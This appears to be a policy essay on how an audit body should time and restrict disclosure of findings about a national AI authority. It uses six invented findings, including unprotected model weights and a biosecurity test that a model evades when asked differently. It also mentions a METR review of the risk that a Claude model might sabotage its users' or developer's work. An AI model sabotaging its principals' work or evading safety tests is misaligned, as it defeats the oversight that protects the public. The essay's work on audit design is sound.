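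People who find flaws in software also use deadlines. Google's Project Zero team normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If the maker issues a fix within the 90 days, the team usually publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has done so, names the product and gives the date the deadline expires.

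The software practice normally makes flaws public once they are repaired, while the accounting rule keeps repaired flaws secret permanently. The software practice is better for an AI authority in this respect, because other countries can learn from the flaw and the authority gets credit for the repair. But the practice also includes a threat to publish details of unrepaired flaws, which would be reckless if the flaw were in the protection of a dangerous model. An audit body could instead publish that the authority had missed its deadline and keep the technical details secret.

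### An invented audit with six findings

Suppose auditors visit a national AI authority that has 40 employees and supervises two developers of advanced models. They tell the authority their six findings before they leave, on day 0, and issue a final report on day 90, after the government has corrected factual errors. A cleared group of about ten specialists from other member states can read restricted material. The schedule below is one reasonable way to release the findings.

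| Finding | Audited state | Other member states | Cleared group | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few technical staff | Day 0 | Day 90 | No extra access | Day 90 |
| No power to inspect | Day 0 | Day 90 | No extra access | Day 90 |
| Official owns shares in a developer | Day 0, through the minister | Day 90, without the name | No extra access | Day 90, without the name; outcome by month 6 |
| Incident reports handled late | Day 0 | Day 90, without the reports | No extra access | Day 90, without the reports |
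| Model weights poorly protected | Day 0, and the developer | Day 90, in general terms | Day 30, if still unrepaired | Day 90, in a count only; general terms after repair, or at month 12 |
| Test misses a dangerous capability | Day 0 | Day 15, which test to stop relying on | Day 15, in full | Day 90, in a count only; general terms after replacement, or at month 6 |

#### Too few technical staff

Only two of the authority's employees can test a model for dangerous capabilities, although its plan calls for eight. The public should have both numbers on day 90. A year of secrecy would achieve little, because the authority probably could not fill six specialist posts in that time. Ministers are more likely to fund the posts if voters and members of parliament know about the shortage.

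A reckless developer could conclude from the finding that nobody will check its work, but it deals with the authority every week and has probably noticed who attends the meetings. The report should leave out which kinds of test the two employees can run, since that would show which dangers the authority cannot assess.

#### No power to inspect

The authority may ask for documents but cannot enter a developer's offices or data centres without permission. Anyone can learn this by reading the law, so there is no reason to restrict the finding for longer than the 90 days needed to check it.

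Publication could still do some harm. A company that had let inspectors in out of habit might learn that it was free to refuse, and the authority would lose access until parliament changed the law, which could take months or years. But a company with lawyers will discover its rights anyway as soon as an inspection threatens to be expensive. The authority is better off discovering this gap in its powers before it urgently needs access after an incident.

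#### An official with a financial conflict

The deputy head, who approves the inspection plan, owns shares in one of the two developers. Auditors should report this to the minister, because the authority's own management might warn the official or suppress the complaint. The public should learn on day 90 that a senior official had a financial interest in a supervised company and that the authority had no procedure for detecting it. Auditors can withhold the official's name until the national disciplinary process, since an audit is not a hearing and the official may have an explanation.

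If an authority has only one deputy head, the job title identifies that person even when the name is left out. Auditors could write "a senior official", which covers perhaps five people, but then the other four come under suspicion too. That seems tolerable for a few months but unfair for much longer, so the government should have to announce the outcome of the inquiry by month 6. If it has reached no decision by then, the audit body should publish that fact, so that the conflict can't be hidden by a slow inquiry.

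#### Late handling of incident reports

National rules give the authority 10 days to assess each incident report, but the auditors find that it usually takes 70. They should publish the delay, its cause and the number of reports waiting, but not the reports themselves. The reports may describe weaknesses in a model, and California and New York would both keep them confidential.

If an audit finds that an authority has a backlog of unread reports from developers, someone planning to misuse a model could infer that the authority will take weeks to respond. That is a reason to keep the finding private for a short time, which the 90 days before the final report allow. An authority can clear a backlog in that time by moving staff, and the final report can then record both the delay and how it was fixed. Developers who learn that officials left their reports unread may put less effort into future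 ones, but those who wrote to the authority and got no answer already know about the problem.

#### Weak protection of model weights

The authority accepted one developer's written assurance that few people could copy its model weights. The authority's files show that this was untrue, but nobody followed it up. The developer and the authority need the details on day 0, because a repair made after a theft would not recover the stolen copy.

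The audit body should keep the details secret but eventually disclose the authority's failure to check. After a verified repair, it should publish a general statement that the authority had relied on an unverified assurance about security. If the developer has not repaired the weakness by month 12, the audit body should publish the statement anyway, without naming the company. Suppose publishing before the repair raises the daily risk of theft by a quarter. Using the comparison of risk and repair time applied to aviation security, publication would then reduce the total risk only if it shortened the remaining repair time by more than a fifth. That seems plausible after a year of inaction, although the statement would be of some help to a thief choosing between two developers.

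The cleared group is the weakest part of this arrangement. Other governments have an interest in knowing that a powerful model might be stolen, but some of them may want the weights themselves, and their specialists still work for them after being cleared. Outside experts are also targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The group should therefore learn how serious the weakness is and whether the developer has fixed it, but not the company's name or how the weakness could be exploited. If the audited state trusts none of the proposed members, an outside reviewer could confirm the fix instead.

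#### A test that misses a dangerous capability

The authority uses a standard test to check whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. The auditors learn that a model passed the test but can still give such help when asked in a different way. Other authorities may rely on the same test, and if they weren't told, the same danger would go undetected in several countries. By day 15, those authorities should know which test to stop relying on, and the specialists in the cleared group should know why, so that they can build a better one.

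The general public should initially see only that the auditors have withheld a finding. If the auditors announced that the test was faulty, malicious users would know to try the models that had passed it. Once a better test is in use, or at month 6 at the latest, the audit body should publish that a safety test had given false reassurance. It should not publish how to get around the test while people can still use an affected model, which may be forever if anyone can download the model's weights.

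When people are using a model that the government wrongly believes to be safe, the authority can protect them without explaining the fault. It can order a new test, restrict the model or ask the developer to add safeguards. If it does none of these, the cleared group will know, and the six-month limit keeps the authority from hiding its inaction for long. The public might still reasonably claim a right to know, and that argument would be decisive if publication were the only way to protect them.

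### Stopping governments from hiding weak oversight

Suppose the government asks the audit body to withhold all six findings on national security grounds. The government could claim that enemies would exploit the staff shortage, that companies would exploit the gap in the law, and that foreign spies might blackmail the deputy head. Each of these claims could be true, so somebody has to test them.

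An outside reviewer could compare the full report with the public version and reject weak claims for withholding material. AI companies already accept something like this. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, and METR (2025) commented on the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version that included five passages missing from the public one. METR (2026) also received an unredacted report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work.

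But these reviews depended on the company's cooperation. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any of the participating companies could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR noted a redaction in the text only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that it had not designed the exercise to provide "robust accountability". A reviewer of government audits would need more: a right to the full text, a term of office that the audited state cannot end, and permission to publish a disagreement.

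Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose that over several audits governments ask to withhold 20 findings, of which five are dangerous and 15 are only embarrassing. A reviewer who judges 90% of each kind correctly will, on average, release 0.5 dangerous findings and withhold 1.5 embarrassing ones. A more cautious reviewer might mistakenly release only 2% of the dangerous findings but withhold 30% of the embarrassing ones, which averages 0.1 dangerous findings released and 4.5 embarrassing ones withheld. The cautious reviewer is the better choice, because a later review can release findings that were withheld by mistake, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous one.

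That later review needs a date. In the schedule above, the public automatically learns of an authority's failure after six or twelve months, while technical details require a new decision. If everything were released automatically, an official who forgot to renew a restriction could expose a weakness that had not been fixed, while automatic renewal might keep the findings secret for decades. The review also has to happen before the evidence is discarded. California and New York require developers to keep unredacted documents for only five years, so a reviewer who reopened a redaction after ten might have no original to compare it with.

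Publishing a count of withheld findings would take little effort and would show when a government relied heavily on secrecy. If one country withheld two findings and a similar country withheld 15, journalists and other governments could ask why. Auditors could manipulate the count, though, by combining ten failures into one broad finding. Counting failed audit questions instead would prevent this, as long as every country's auditors used the same questions. Neither a count nor a reviewer who sees only the two versions of the report would reveal weaknesses that the auditors left out of the full report to please their hosts.

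### Putting withheld findings into the public score

If an audit's score leaves out withheld findings, a government can raise its score by having failures treated as sensitive. Suppose an audit has 100 equally weighted questions and each of the six findings accounts for one failure. The true score is 94 per cent. If the body withholds the findings about weights and testing and removes those two questions from the calculation, the score rises to 94 out of 98, or almost 96 per cent. If the government gets all six withheld, it scores 100 per cent. If withheld failures count in full, the score stays at 94 per cent however many are withheld.

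If a score includes withheld failures, a reader can work out how many there are. When a state passes 94 of 100 questions and the report describes four failures, two more must have been withheld. This reveals no more than the public count does. Separate scores for each subject are riskier because they can reveal what a withheld failure is about. If the state scores 90 per cent on ten surveillance questions and the report describes no fault in surveillance, the withheld failure probably concerns an inspection of one of the country's two developers.

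The audit body could avoid this by giving one combined score for approvals, surveillance and the resolution of problems, though readers would then learn less about the areas that tend to score lowest in aviation audits. The audit body should also update every country's score on the same day each year. If it changed a score as soon as auditors verified a secret repair, an attacker could tell from the change when a weakness had been fixed. An unchanged score a year later would still suggest that the weakness remained, but the attacker would not know what it was.

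In a country with only one advanced developer, even the total number of withheld failures could point to that company. The audit body could report "two or fewer" withheld failures for every such country, including those with none, and give the score as a range so that nobody could work out the exact number by subtraction. An attacker would then learn little, but a government could hide two embarrassing failures without any visible effect on its published results. This exception should apply only if the outside reviewer has read the withheld findings and agrees that an exact count would point to the developer's weakness.
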